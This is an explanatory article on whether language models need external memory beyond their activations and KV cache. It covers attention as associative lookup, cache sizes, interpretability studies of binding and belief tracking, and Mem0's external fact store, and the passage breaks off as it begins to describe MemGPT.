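# Whether language models need explicit external memory beyond their internal activations

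## Where a language model keeps information while it works

A language model is a program that reads text and calculates which word is likely to come next. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. To write a reply, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. As it works, the system has to keep track of information such as a name the user gave ten pages ago, a half-finished sum or a plan. Some of this information is in the numbers the model computes as it reads, called its *activations*. Some can be stored outside the model, in records such as notes, files and databases. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs those outside records, partly because they are imprecise about what counts as inside or outside the model and what "need" means.

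### One sentence through a transformer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Software might split the unfinished sentence "Maria put the key in the" into six tokens, one for each word, before the model reads it.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first looks up each token in a table that gives a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. The list had 512 entries in the original model and can have more than ten thousand in large models today. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum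 is called the token's *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information added to the stream persists until a later layer removes it, and they compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on every position separately. *Attention* is the only part that moves information from one position to another. To do this the model multiplies each position's vector by trained matrices and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

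Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights. At the final "the" of the example, attention might put most of its weight on "put" and "key" and copy over the information that a small object is going into something. Later layers could then use that information to make "drawer" more probable than "ocean". Each layer runs many of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

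After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, say "drawer", and appends it at position seven. To process this token, the model needs the keys and values of the six earlier positions at every layer. Those have not changed, because the model blocks attention to later positions, so nothing after "Maria" can alter the numbers computed for "Maria". The software therefore stores the old keys and values in the *KV cache* instead of computing them again. The cache leaves out old queries, since only the position that produced a query uses it.

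### Four places

While a language model works, it can keep information in four places, which differ in how long they last, who can read them and how they change.

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training fixed) | Until someone trains or edits the model again | The model, at every step; people only through indirect study | Training or specialised editing |
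| Activations, including the KV cache | Usually one session, unless software saves the cache | The same model; people only with research tools | Running the model on text |
| Text in the context window | As long as software keeps supplying it | The model, and anyone with access to the text | Adding, cutting or rewriting text |
| External store (file, database, list of notes) | Until someone deletes it | People and ordinary programs; the model once an entry enters its context | Ordinary file and database operations |

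The *context window* is the longest stretch of text a model can attend to at once. When a user returns to a chat after a week, the software ordinarily sends the old text along with the new message. The model's weights are unchanged, though the user may have the impression that it remembered the conversation. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, call language models natively stateless because each run is independent of the last, and the surrounding system has to supply any continuity.

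The same fact can pass through several of these places. A birthday may be stored in a database, then enter the context window as a line of text, which the model represents in its activations when it processes the line. The birthday enters the weights only if someone trains the model on it.

### The size of the cache

Activations are bulky. For a standard transformer the KV cache takes, per token:

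bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. The number of key-value heads can be smaller than the number of heads that produce queries, since in many models several query heads share one set of keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works the formula for Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each value in 2 bytes:

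2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a longish novel, therefore needs about 33 GB. At 131,072 tokens, a model with the same dimensions needs 42.9 GB, which *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) puts at about 31% of the size of the model's weights.

In *KV-LTM*, a proposal for saving caches as the long-term memory of personal assistants, Kfir and Kfir (2026) assume about 4.5 bytes of text per token. At that rate, the text of the 100,000 tokens takes up about 450 kilobytes, and the cache is more than 70,000 times larger. For an assistant that handles 30,000 tokens a day, they calculate that a model of this size would produce 3.59 terabytes of cache a year, against 49 megabytes of text. The daily volume is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but the ratio of cache to text does not depend on it.

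Newer designs use less memory per token. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the rest keep a state whose size does not grow with the text. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives 65,536 bytes per token for the attention layers, a fifth of the Llama figure. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector in each layer and needs 69,120 bytes per token, according to Singh's calculation. Both caches still grow in proportion to the text and are about 15,000 times its size.

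### The tokens determine the cache

If the weights are fixed and the context is intact, 33 GB of activations contain no information that is missing from the 450 KB of text.

Every key and value in the cache is a function of the tokens and the model's weights. The starting vectors depend only on the tokens and their positions. Each layer applies fixed matrices to the vectors it receives to get queries, keys and values, takes weighted averages by a fixed rule, and adds the results back. If the vectors entering a layer depend only on the tokens so far, the vectors leaving it do too, and this holds through all 80 layers. Chance enters only when the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, and that token then becomes part of the text. The software can therefore delete the whole cache and rebuild it by running the model over the tokens again.

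Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give this a formal statement. Once the residual vectors at any one layer are known for all positions, the cache adds zero information about the next token. In symbols, with h for those vectors and x for the next token:

I(K, V ; x | h) = 0

The statement covers layer zero, where the residual vectors are the starting vectors of the tokens, so it includes the claim about text. In a test, six models with 135 million to 4 billion weights each generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs matched token for token. The models were small and the runs short, but this matters less than it would for most experiments because the result follows from the design of the network. The test mainly confirms that real software behaves as the algebra requires. The shortcut of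 rebuilding old keys from the residual vector alone does not work in layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, because those keys also depend on a token's place in the window.

A restored cache equals a fresh reading only under conditions that practical systems often break. Kfir and Kfir list what has to stay the same: the complete preceding text, including any fixed instructions; the weights; the numbering and encoding of positions; the rules about which positions may attend to which; and the cached numbers themselves, with none rounded or discarded to save space. Even then, the two are exactly equal only in ideal arithmetic. Real hardware rounds numbers and may add them in a different order from one run to the next, so Kfir and Kfir propose testing for agreement within a tolerance instead of assuming it.

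Some failures go beyond rounding error. If software replaces the first half of a conversation with a summary and deletes the original (*compaction*), nobody can rebuild the activations that the original produced. If a model processes two documents separately and software joins their caches, the result differs from a joint reading because no position in the second document attended to the first. A cache is also useless to a model with different weights, though any model can read the text.

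The cache stores the results of computation the model has already done on the text. If the cache is lost, the model has to process the whole text again before it can continue, which takes substantial computing time for 100,000 tokens. But as long as the text survives, no information about the conversation is lost. This complicates the claim that a model remembers things in its activations, because the same things can ordinarily be recovered from a record that people can read.

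### What makes a memory explicit

A memory is *explicit* if it consists of separate entries, with addresses, that a person or program can read and write without a forward pass (running text through the model's layers). A file of dated notes and a table of customer records are both explicit memories. The weights are not, because they don't store facts as separate entries that someone can look up.

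The KV cache is a less obvious case because it has a slot for every token at every layer, and a programmer can delete any slot. But creating a sensible new entry requires running the model. Even if the programmer deletes the slots for "key" in the example sentence, later positions may still carry information they copied from them. Text in the context window falls between internal activations and explicit external memory. Anyone with access can read and edit it with ordinary tools, and if it is a numbered list it also has addresses, but it affects the model only after the model has turned it into activations.

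Some early neural networks came close to having explicit memory built in. According to *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Memory Networks (2014) put each incoming statement into an empty slot and left the other slots unchanged. To answer a question, they fetched the best-scoring slot and, if needed, another one scored against both the question and the first slot. The Neural Turing Machine, from the same year, could also revise what it had stored. Its controller, a smaller network, wrote by fading part of the old contents and adding new ones, which *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) expresses as M(t) = (1 − R) ⊙ M(t−1) + A, where R marks what to erase and A is the addition. All of this happened inside the network's own computation and was what *Multigrid Neural Memory* (2019) calls differentiable, so training could tune the reading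 and writing along with everything else. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) simplified the scheme, and Vaswani and colleagues mention that line of work as background to their own. Their transformer dropped both the separate memory and the recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that earlier networks updated at each step, and used attention to search the sequence itself. Chang's blog post *Continual Learning and Memory (2)* explains that a fixed-size state overflows and permanently loses information, whereas attention keeps every past token available but requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence length.

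The vocabulary is still unsettled, and surveys variously class the KV cache as implicit, parametric or working memory. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it implicit because the architecture determines how the model accesses it. The survey calls a store explicit if it has its own addressing, retrieval and updating, even when it is a module inside the network. It leaves out the notes and files that software agents keep, which many engineers would think of first. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit" for the weights and "explicit" for external storage, with a further class for the memory of agents. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups activations and KV caches with the weights as "parametric" memory, in contrast to external stores. Liang and colleagues class the context window and its cache separately,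 as working memory. A paper that reports a benefit from "explicit memory" may therefore be describing a component that no user could open and read.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Memory in Large Language Models* that there is no consensus even on whether the documents in a retrieval system count as external or contextual memory. Each document is stored in a database outside the model. *Retrieval* selects a document and copies it as text into the model's context window, and the model turns it into activations as it reads, as it does with any other text. This kind of external memory therefore always works through activations. The dispute is about where the record is kept between uses, and in what form.

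### Three senses of "need"

A claim that models need external memory can mean that some task is impossible without it. For example, when a conversation outgrows the context window, the software may drop the beginning. If no copy of the opening message survives anywhere, the model can't quote it word for word, however well it uses its activations. Supporting this kind of claim requires a proof or a clear case in which the information is missing.

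More often the claim is about performance. A system could manage without an external store by rereading everything each time, but it would be less accurate, slower or more expensive. The gap between 33 GB and 450 kilobytes bears on this claim, as do the time and computation spent on rereading and the errors caused by incomplete notes. Only measurement can settle it, and the answer may change with the model, the task and the price of hardware.

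A readable store could also be worth having for the control it gives people over recorded information, even if it didn't improve accuracy. A user might ask a company to delete her old address, or a doctor might want to see what an assistant has recorded about a patient. Somebody has to be able to find the item, change it, and rely on the system to behave differently afterwards. A model with perfect recall could still fail here if nobody can tell where the address is stored.

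Arguments can easily shift from one of these senses to another. A transformer can reconstruct its activations from the text, but this shows only that reconstruction is possible, not how much computation it takes. Reconstruction also depends on someone having kept the text. A model that works from its full conversation may have no database or notes, but it still relies on a record outside its activations.

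## The view that activations are already a working memory

One view is that a transformer already has a working memory. In psychology, *working memory* means information that someone holds briefly while using it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. A working memory needs a way to write information, find it again and read it. In a transformer, every position writes keys and values into the KV cache, queries find the relevant entries by their content, and later layers use the retrieved information. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes keys as addresses, values as content, and the transformer with its cache as a "recurrent memory system that appends new key–value pairs".

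Most researchers who describe transformers this way are trying to understand the networks and don't object to databases. Still, their findings are the best support for the view. The way the software works also supports it, because once a model has read a text, attention uses only the cache. A program could then delete the text without changing how the model answers questions about it.

### Lookup by content

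An ordinary computer memory finds an item by its location, and the program has to know the location in advance. Attention finds it by how well its key matches the query. For a single query q, the attention formula becomes:

output = Σᵢ softmax(q·kᵢ / √d) vᵢ

Suppose a story has mentioned a drawer, a table and a garden, and the model has to continue "Maria found the key in the". In one attention head, the query might score 8 against the key stored at "drawer", 2 against "table" and 1 against "garden". Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

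| Stored item | Score | e to the score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 8 | 2,981.0 | 99.7% |
| table | 2 | 7.4 | 0.2% |
| garden | 1 | 2.7 | 0.1% |

The output is almost a pure copy of the value stored at "drawer". Nobody had to give the drawer an address.

If the drawer's score stays at 8 but there are 100,000 other entries that score 0, each of those entries contributes e⁰ = 1, so the total is 102,981 and the drawer's share drops to about 3%. The other 97% of the output is an average of irrelevant values. The drawer's entry is still intact in the cache, but this head can barely read it. The drawer's score would have to be 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, to get half the weight, and about 17 to get 99.7%. Each tenfold increase in irrelevant entries raises the required score by another 2.3.

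Recall from a long context gets diluted unless scores grow at least logarithmically with its length. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in general form. The *temperature* is a number that divides the scores before softmax. For any fixed temperature and any fixed gap between the right entry and the rest, only a finite number of items can be stored and retrieved. That number rises exponentially as the temperature falls, so a head with a lower temperature can retrieve from a much longer text. Near-matches are a worse problem than length. If the story mentions a second drawer that also scores 8, the first gets no more than half the weight, even in a text of three sentences.

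This kind of lookup is older than transformers. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and, given a partial or noisy cue, settles on the stored pattern that resembles it most. Such a system is an *associative memory*. The original version holds few patterns: about 0.138 times the number of dimensions if small errors are acceptable, or roughly 18 patterns in 128 dimensions. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended a newer version to continuous vectors and derived a rule for updating the cue ξ, where the columns of X are the stored patterns and β sets the sharpness:

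ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

If β is 1/√d and trained matrices produce the queries, keys and values, this update rule is the attention formula. The number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, and it normally retrieves a pattern in one update.

At ordinary sizes, the proof guarantees less storage than "exponentially" suggests. In a 75-dimensional case for which Ramsauer and colleagues state the constants, their formula guarantees only about 11 patterns. With the same settings and 128 dimensions, a common size for one head, it guarantees roughly 450. A real head may do far better than these minimums, but they apply to random patterns, which are easier to tell apart than patterns for similar things, such as two drawers in the same kitchen. The theorem's upper limit on retrieval error rises in proportion to the number of stored patterns and falls exponentially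 with *separation*, the gap between a pattern's match with itself and its best match with any other. The example of 100,000 irrelevant entries above shows the same trade-off.

If no pattern stands out, the update returns roughly the average of all the patterns, and if a few similar patterns stand out together, it returns their average. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over subsets. Much of attention is therefore closer to summarising than to looking something up. According to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025), attention also matches the general Hopfield network only in a limiting case, where one part of the network's state adjusts instantly to the rest.

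Precise recall depends heavily on the exponential in softmax. Linear attention, which uses less compute, drops the exponential and adds all key-value pairs into one fixed-size table. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) shows that when a query equal to one stored key reads from this table, it retrieves the right value plus noise. Every other pair adds to the noise in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the query. Beyond a certain number of pairs, accuracy falls quickly, which helps explain why linear transformers often do badly at precise recall from long texts.

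Having room for many items doesn't guarantee that a query will select the right one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats selection as a separate problem and examines how many key and query dimensions a model needs to pick out the correct entries in any context. Most of the failures described below are selection failures.

### What a position can store

The residual stream is useful as a memory because it can store more at each position than the word already in the text. Elhage and colleagues argue that the stream at one position often reserves some of its dimensions for information about other tokens. Attention heads move information between positions, and where a head reads from is determined separately from what it copies. Each head handles only 64 or 128 numbers at a time in a stream that may have thousands, so different heads can write to different parts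 of it without interfering.

Space in the residual stream is still scarce. The feed-forward part of a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and later positions receive only what that part adds back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads perform "memory management," clearing space by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative.

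Clearing of this kind works only on a vector that the model is still computing. Once a position's keys and values are in the cache, later text doesn't change them. If Maria moves the key from the drawer to her bag, the model adds entries for the bag but keeps those for the drawer. It then has to give the newer entries more weight at every later lookup, which is difficult because attention is bad at separating entries that are so similar.

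### An induction head, step by step

The best-understood example of a model writing and reading this memory is the *induction head*, a pair of attention heads that continues a phrase the text has used before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head continues with "sat on the mat". It works as follows:

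1. At the first "sat", a head in an early layer attends to the position just before and copies "cat" into the residual stream of "sat".
2. A head in a later layer computes a key for "sat" from the copied information. The key now represents "the word before this one was *cat*".
3. At the second "cat", the later head computes a query that matches this key, so its attention goes to the first "sat".
4. The value at that position represents "sat". The head adds it to the stream at the second "cat", and "sat" becomes a more probable next word.

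The same steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat". The circuit needs two layers because one head uses the output of another in an earlier layer, and single-layer models don't develop it.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. No training text contains these sequences, so the weights can supply the procedure for repeating them, but the tokens themselves have to come from the activations. The test clearly demonstrates memory within a context, though the task is trivial.

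It is less certain whether induction heads explain more than copying. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads in more than 50,000 trials. The induction heads appeared early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when the models also abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Some heads also matched words that were similar but not identical, such as the same word in two languages, which helped with translation. The evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context is causal for small models made only of attention layers but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, mainly correlational for large models.

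### Keeping Alice and Bob apart

An induction head finds what followed the current token the last time it appeared, but most questions about a text need something else. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, even though all four names are in the same context. Researchers call this *binding*. The weights may store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but they can't store the fact that this Bob lives there, because someone made it up for the test.

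Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who use this example in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model attaches a matching label to both members of a pair. The label is a vector, and the model adds it to the vector that represents the person or the country:

vector at "Thailand" = (representation of Thailand) + (label for the second pair)

The vector at "Bob" contains a partner label for the second pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label goes with his.

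If the labels are added, an experimenter should be able to subtract them and add others. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the labels inside a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights without changing the text. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the text, adjusted for the model's general bias toward some answers.

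| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Labels of the two countries swapped | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Labels of the two people swapped | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swapped | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both changed with random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of labels makes the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets restores the correct pairs, and random vectors have no effect, so the errors don't come from general damage to the activations. This may be the strongest single result for the view that activations are a memory, because when the text and the activations gave different cities for Bob, the model's answer matched the activations.

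The labels don't simply encode word positions in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed. When labels lie close together, the model has trouble telling them apart, and its accuracy drops towards 50%, which is chance level with two options. The labels also carry over between tasks. With three pairs, where chance is 33%, label differences taken from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy on the countries task, compared with 88% for differences taken from the countries task itself. Differences from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%.

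The texts were short, with two or three pairs each. In one question-answering task, Feng and Steinhardt found that the model used a different mechanism. The effect was stronger in larger models.

### Longer lists

Retrieval works differently with twenty pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) identifies three mechanisms that a model uses to pick an answer from a longer list. The *positional* mechanism retrieves the answer by its pair's place in the list ("the second pair"). The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question ("whatever goes with Ann"). The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model has already obtained.

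Their experiments separate the three by moving a vector from one run to another. In the first run, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and a question about what Tim loves. In the second, it reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and a question about what Ann loves. The residual vector at the last token of the second run, taken from a layer just before the model fetches the answer, replaces the vector at the same place in the first run. If the vector represents "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If it represents "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

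The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't contain anything about tea. If someone asks who loves tea, the model can't find Tim by searching for an entry "Tim" tagged with "tea", and needs another way to get to him. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the mechanism used a pointer and not just the answer itself by making the answer in the second run "cod", a word missing from the first. The model did not say "cod" when given the vector from the same layer as before, but it did when given the vector from one layer later, after retrieval.

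In lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism controls the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers land on groups near the right one, as though the vector represented only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive signals are more precise and make up for much of this weakness. A formula combining all three predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

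These detailed figures come mainly from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. All nine models in the study, with 2 to 72 billion weights, showed the pattern on two tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran all ten tasks on two of the models.

They then put filler sentences between the groups. The mixture stayed much the same at first, but the lexical signal weakened as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. This problem differs from dilution, although the entry is still in the cache in both cases. In the drawer example, the query is exact but there are too many entries, whereas here the query itself has become vague.

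In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) study why a query matches one key and not another. They compare how queries and keys vary together when they share a feature and when they don't, and the difference isolates the directions that represent the feature. In a small trained attention head, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one item to the other. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they found separate sets of directions for a word's category and for binding. An attention score can then be split into a part due to category, a part due to binding and an unexplained remainder. So when attention addresses memory by content, the address is a sum of several properties, and a query can match on any of them.

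### Stories in which people know different things

Following a story takes more working memory than retrieving a fact from a list, because the reader has to keep track of what has happened to several objects and who knows about it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote short stories of this kind. In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither sees what the other does, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

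Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in order of appearance. At the word "coffee", the residual stream holds the marks for Carla and the cup, which serve as an *address*, and the mark for "second drink", which is the *payload*. The marks for Carla and the cup are also present at the end of the question, where they serve as a *pointer*. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload. A second lookup uses the payload to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these lookups a *lookback*.

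The best evidence is a wrong answer that Llama-3-70B gave when researchers copied a vector between two of its runs. In one run, the model read a story whose correct answer was "coffee". In the other, it read a story with different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, whose correct answer was "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the "tea" run into the "coffee" run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases they tried. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the vector contained an instruction to fetch the first drink, not yet the drink itself, and the first drink in the "coffee" story was beer.

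An induction head copies information about a word only to the position after it. In a lookback, the model copies the same reference to both the position that holds the content and the position that will need it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would produce this arrangement because the model processes the text before the question appears, so it helps to store each fact under several references that a later question might use.

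If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model computes another mark for that relation and uses it to look up what Carla did, which changes its answers about what Bob believes. Prakash and colleagues also found the lookbacks in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and on a separate set of stories. They analysed only stories with two characters and two objects, and only those the model had answered correctly. Each container is filled once, so the experiments don't show how a model replaces an old value with a new one, the task that should give an append-only memory the most trouble.

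### One vector against the whole cache

People sometimes picture a model's memory as a single state that summarizes all the text so far. The natural candidate would be the last hidden vector, from which the model predicts the next word. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) tested how much of the input this vector retains by freezing a model and training a second network to reconstruct the text from the model's last vector.

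| Tokens in the input | Share of tokens recovered, three pretrained models |
|---|---|
| 16 | 35–40% |
| 64 | 11–13% |
| 256 | 6–7% |
| 512 | 5–6% |

Even 5% overstates how much the vector stores. In a related test on smaller networks, Badger recovered 4.7% of 512 tokens from untrained networks, presumably because some words are common enough to guess.

The vector is large enough to store many tokens. When Badger trained networks specifically to reproduce their input, the best design recovered 99.6% of 256 tokens from a single vector. Ordinary models don't do this because their training doesn't reward it. Predicting the next word usually takes only a few earlier words, and if another is needed later, attention can still retrieve it from the cache.

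The figures may be a lower limit, because the pretrained models had about a billion weights or fewer and a stronger reconstruction network might extract more. Earlier researchers recovered whole conversational prompts from a model's outputs, which Badger attributes partly to shorter and less varied inputs. His own recovery rates were higher on mathematical text, at 72% for 16 tokens. But these corrections would not close the gap between a single hidden vector and the cache. For Llama-3-70B, one hidden vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, while the cache for 512 tokens takes up 168 megabytes, about ten thousand times more. If the model has a working memory, it is spread over all positions and layers.

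Experiments that delete parts of the cache also support this view. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) compares six methods of choosing what to delete, at four levels of compression. One of its measures of what is left, log det(I + KKᵀ), increases with the number of different directions that the remaining keys K cover. On questions about scientific papers, methods that preserved more by such measures also led to better answers, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. These correlations can't show that the lost directions caused the errors, but they are what one would expect if the cache served as the model's working memory.

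### What the view concedes

The binding experiments are good evidence that a transformer's activations serve as a working memory, carrying information from one word to the next within a single context. When the software discards the cache, the labels, pointers and payloads disappear. A later session can then use what the text said about Bob only if something outside the network supplies the old text or a saved cache.

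The entries also have no names a person could read. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B stores 64 million key-value pairs, and none is marked "Bob's home". Feng and Steinhardt found the binding labels by building hundreds of artificial passages and averaging the differences between them. Lee and colleagues' method requires a person to decide beforehand which feature to look for. A model can find its own entries because its queries and keys were trained together, but a customer who wants to know what an assistant has recorded about her has no such query to use.

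## The view that memory should be an external store people can read

Most companies that build assistants keep long-term memory outside the network, in files or databases. Their software saves short entries such as "User lives in Lyon", looks them up when they seem relevant and copies them into the model's context. People can read and correct the entries.

### The case against relying on the context window

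Engineers who favour external stores accept that activations work as a memory while the model is reading, but they are concerned with what happens afterwards. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe a user who tells an assistant that she is vegetarian and avoids dairy. When she asks for dinner ideas in a later session, an assistant without her earlier messages suggests chicken. The paper presents a memory system from their employer, also called Mem0.

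The software could avoid this by sending the model all her old messages every time. Chhikara and colleagues argue that longer context windows "merely delay rather than solve" the problem, because months of conversation will eventually outgrow any window. Kfir and Kfir assume 30,000 tokens a day, which would fill a window of 128,000 tokens in just over four days and one of 10 million in about 11 months. Chhikara and colleagues cite models with windows of both sizes, so how soon a conversation outgrows the window depends heavily on the model.

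Chhikara and colleagues also argue that external memory helps even when the whole conversation fits in the context window. A user might mention her diet and then spend hours on programming questions, so the model would have to find one sentence among thousands of tokens of code. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) made a similar point in *MemGPT* when most windows were much smaller, citing evidence that models used long contexts poorly. But in Chhikara and colleagues' own tests, giving the model the whole conversation was the most accurate method, though it was slower and more expensive than using Mem0.

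External stores also give people more control. In its September 2025 announcement *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic promises developers complete control over where their memory data is kept. This benefit doesn't depend on the size of the context window, and a store could provide it even if it didn't make answers more accurate.

### One fact in Mem0

Suppose a user tells an assistant "I live in Lyon", and some months later, in March 2026, "I've just moved to Oslo".

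In the 2025 version of Mem0, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads each new exchange with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it, then writes out the facts worth keeping. For example, if a user's first message mentions living in Lyon, the model extracts "User lives in Lyon". If the store has nothing similar, the software adds this fact as an entry with its own ID.

The second message yields "User lives in Oslo". The software fetches the ten stored entries closest in meaning and shows them to the model along with the new fact. The model picks one of four operations:

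- ADD creates a new entry.
- UPDATE replaces an entry with a more informative version.
- DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store unchanged.

The paper's pseudocode handles the move to Oslo badly. Oslo contradicts Lyon, so the model should choose DELETE, which removes Lyon. But the pseudocode allows only one operation per fact, and DELETE adds nothing, so taken literally, the pseudocode leaves the store with no record of where she lives. UPDATE would do what she expects, except that the pseudocode replaces an entry only if the new one contains more information, and "Oslo" is no more informative than "Lyon". Working software presumably handles this better, but someone has to decide what should happen when a fact changes.

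In April 2026 Mem0 stopped overwriting facts automatically. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key details, and deletion sometimes removed information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, "your old neighborhood" still refers to New York, so Mem0 now adds an entry recording the move and keeps the old one. Mem0 reports much higher scores on memory tests since the change, but it improved its search at the same time, so the scores don't isolate the effect of keeping old facts. Cloudflare, which offers a similar service, also keeps the old version of a fact but returns only the latest one in searches.

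To make an entry searchable, the software computes its *embedding*, a vector from a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Mem0 keeps the text in an ordinary database, the embeddings in another, and links between people, places and other entities in an optional third. When the assistant needs to know something about the user, the software computes an embedding for the query as well and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

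cosine(q, m) = q·m / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the query's vector, m is the entry's vector, and |q| and |m| are their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three are enough for an illustration. Suppose the query "Where does the user live?" has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.2):

| Stored entry | Invented vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| User lives in Lyon | (0.9, 0.0, 0.1) | 0.99 |
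| User moved from Lyon to Oslo in March 2026 | (0.8, 0.0, 0.5) | 0.94 |
| User is vegetarian | (0.0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.13 |

The outdated entry comes first because its wording is closer to the question. The cosine measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether an entry is still true. Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the 2026 version, describes a combined score that also uses keywords, names and time, so that current information ranks higher. By default, a search returns at most ten entries.

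Like attention, this search compares a query with stored vectors. But attention gives every entry some weight, while the search returns a short list and drops the rest. The 100,000 irrelevant entries that outweighed the drawer in the earlier example wouldn't dilute an entry that made the list, but an entry left off the list would contribute nothing.

The application then copies selected entries into the prompt. In Chhikara and colleagues' tests, the prompt also includes instructions to check the timestamps and prefer the most recent entry when two conflict. With both entries in its context, the model can work out that the user lives in Oslo and used to live in Lyon.

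Suppose she moved in February, but the software recorded March because that was when she mentioned it. A person can open the entry, change one word and save it under the same ID. The software has to compute a new embedding for the corrected sentence, but the language model's weights don't change. Mem0 also lets a developer correct up to 1,000 entries at once, for instance after importing faulty customer records.

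### Paging in MemGPT

With Mem0, the application controls when to save and search. Packer and colleagues designed MemGPT so that the model could control this itself. They borrowed from *paging*, in which an operating system moves blocks of data between fast memory and the disk so that a program can use more memory than the computer has. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to the fast memory and external databases to the disk.

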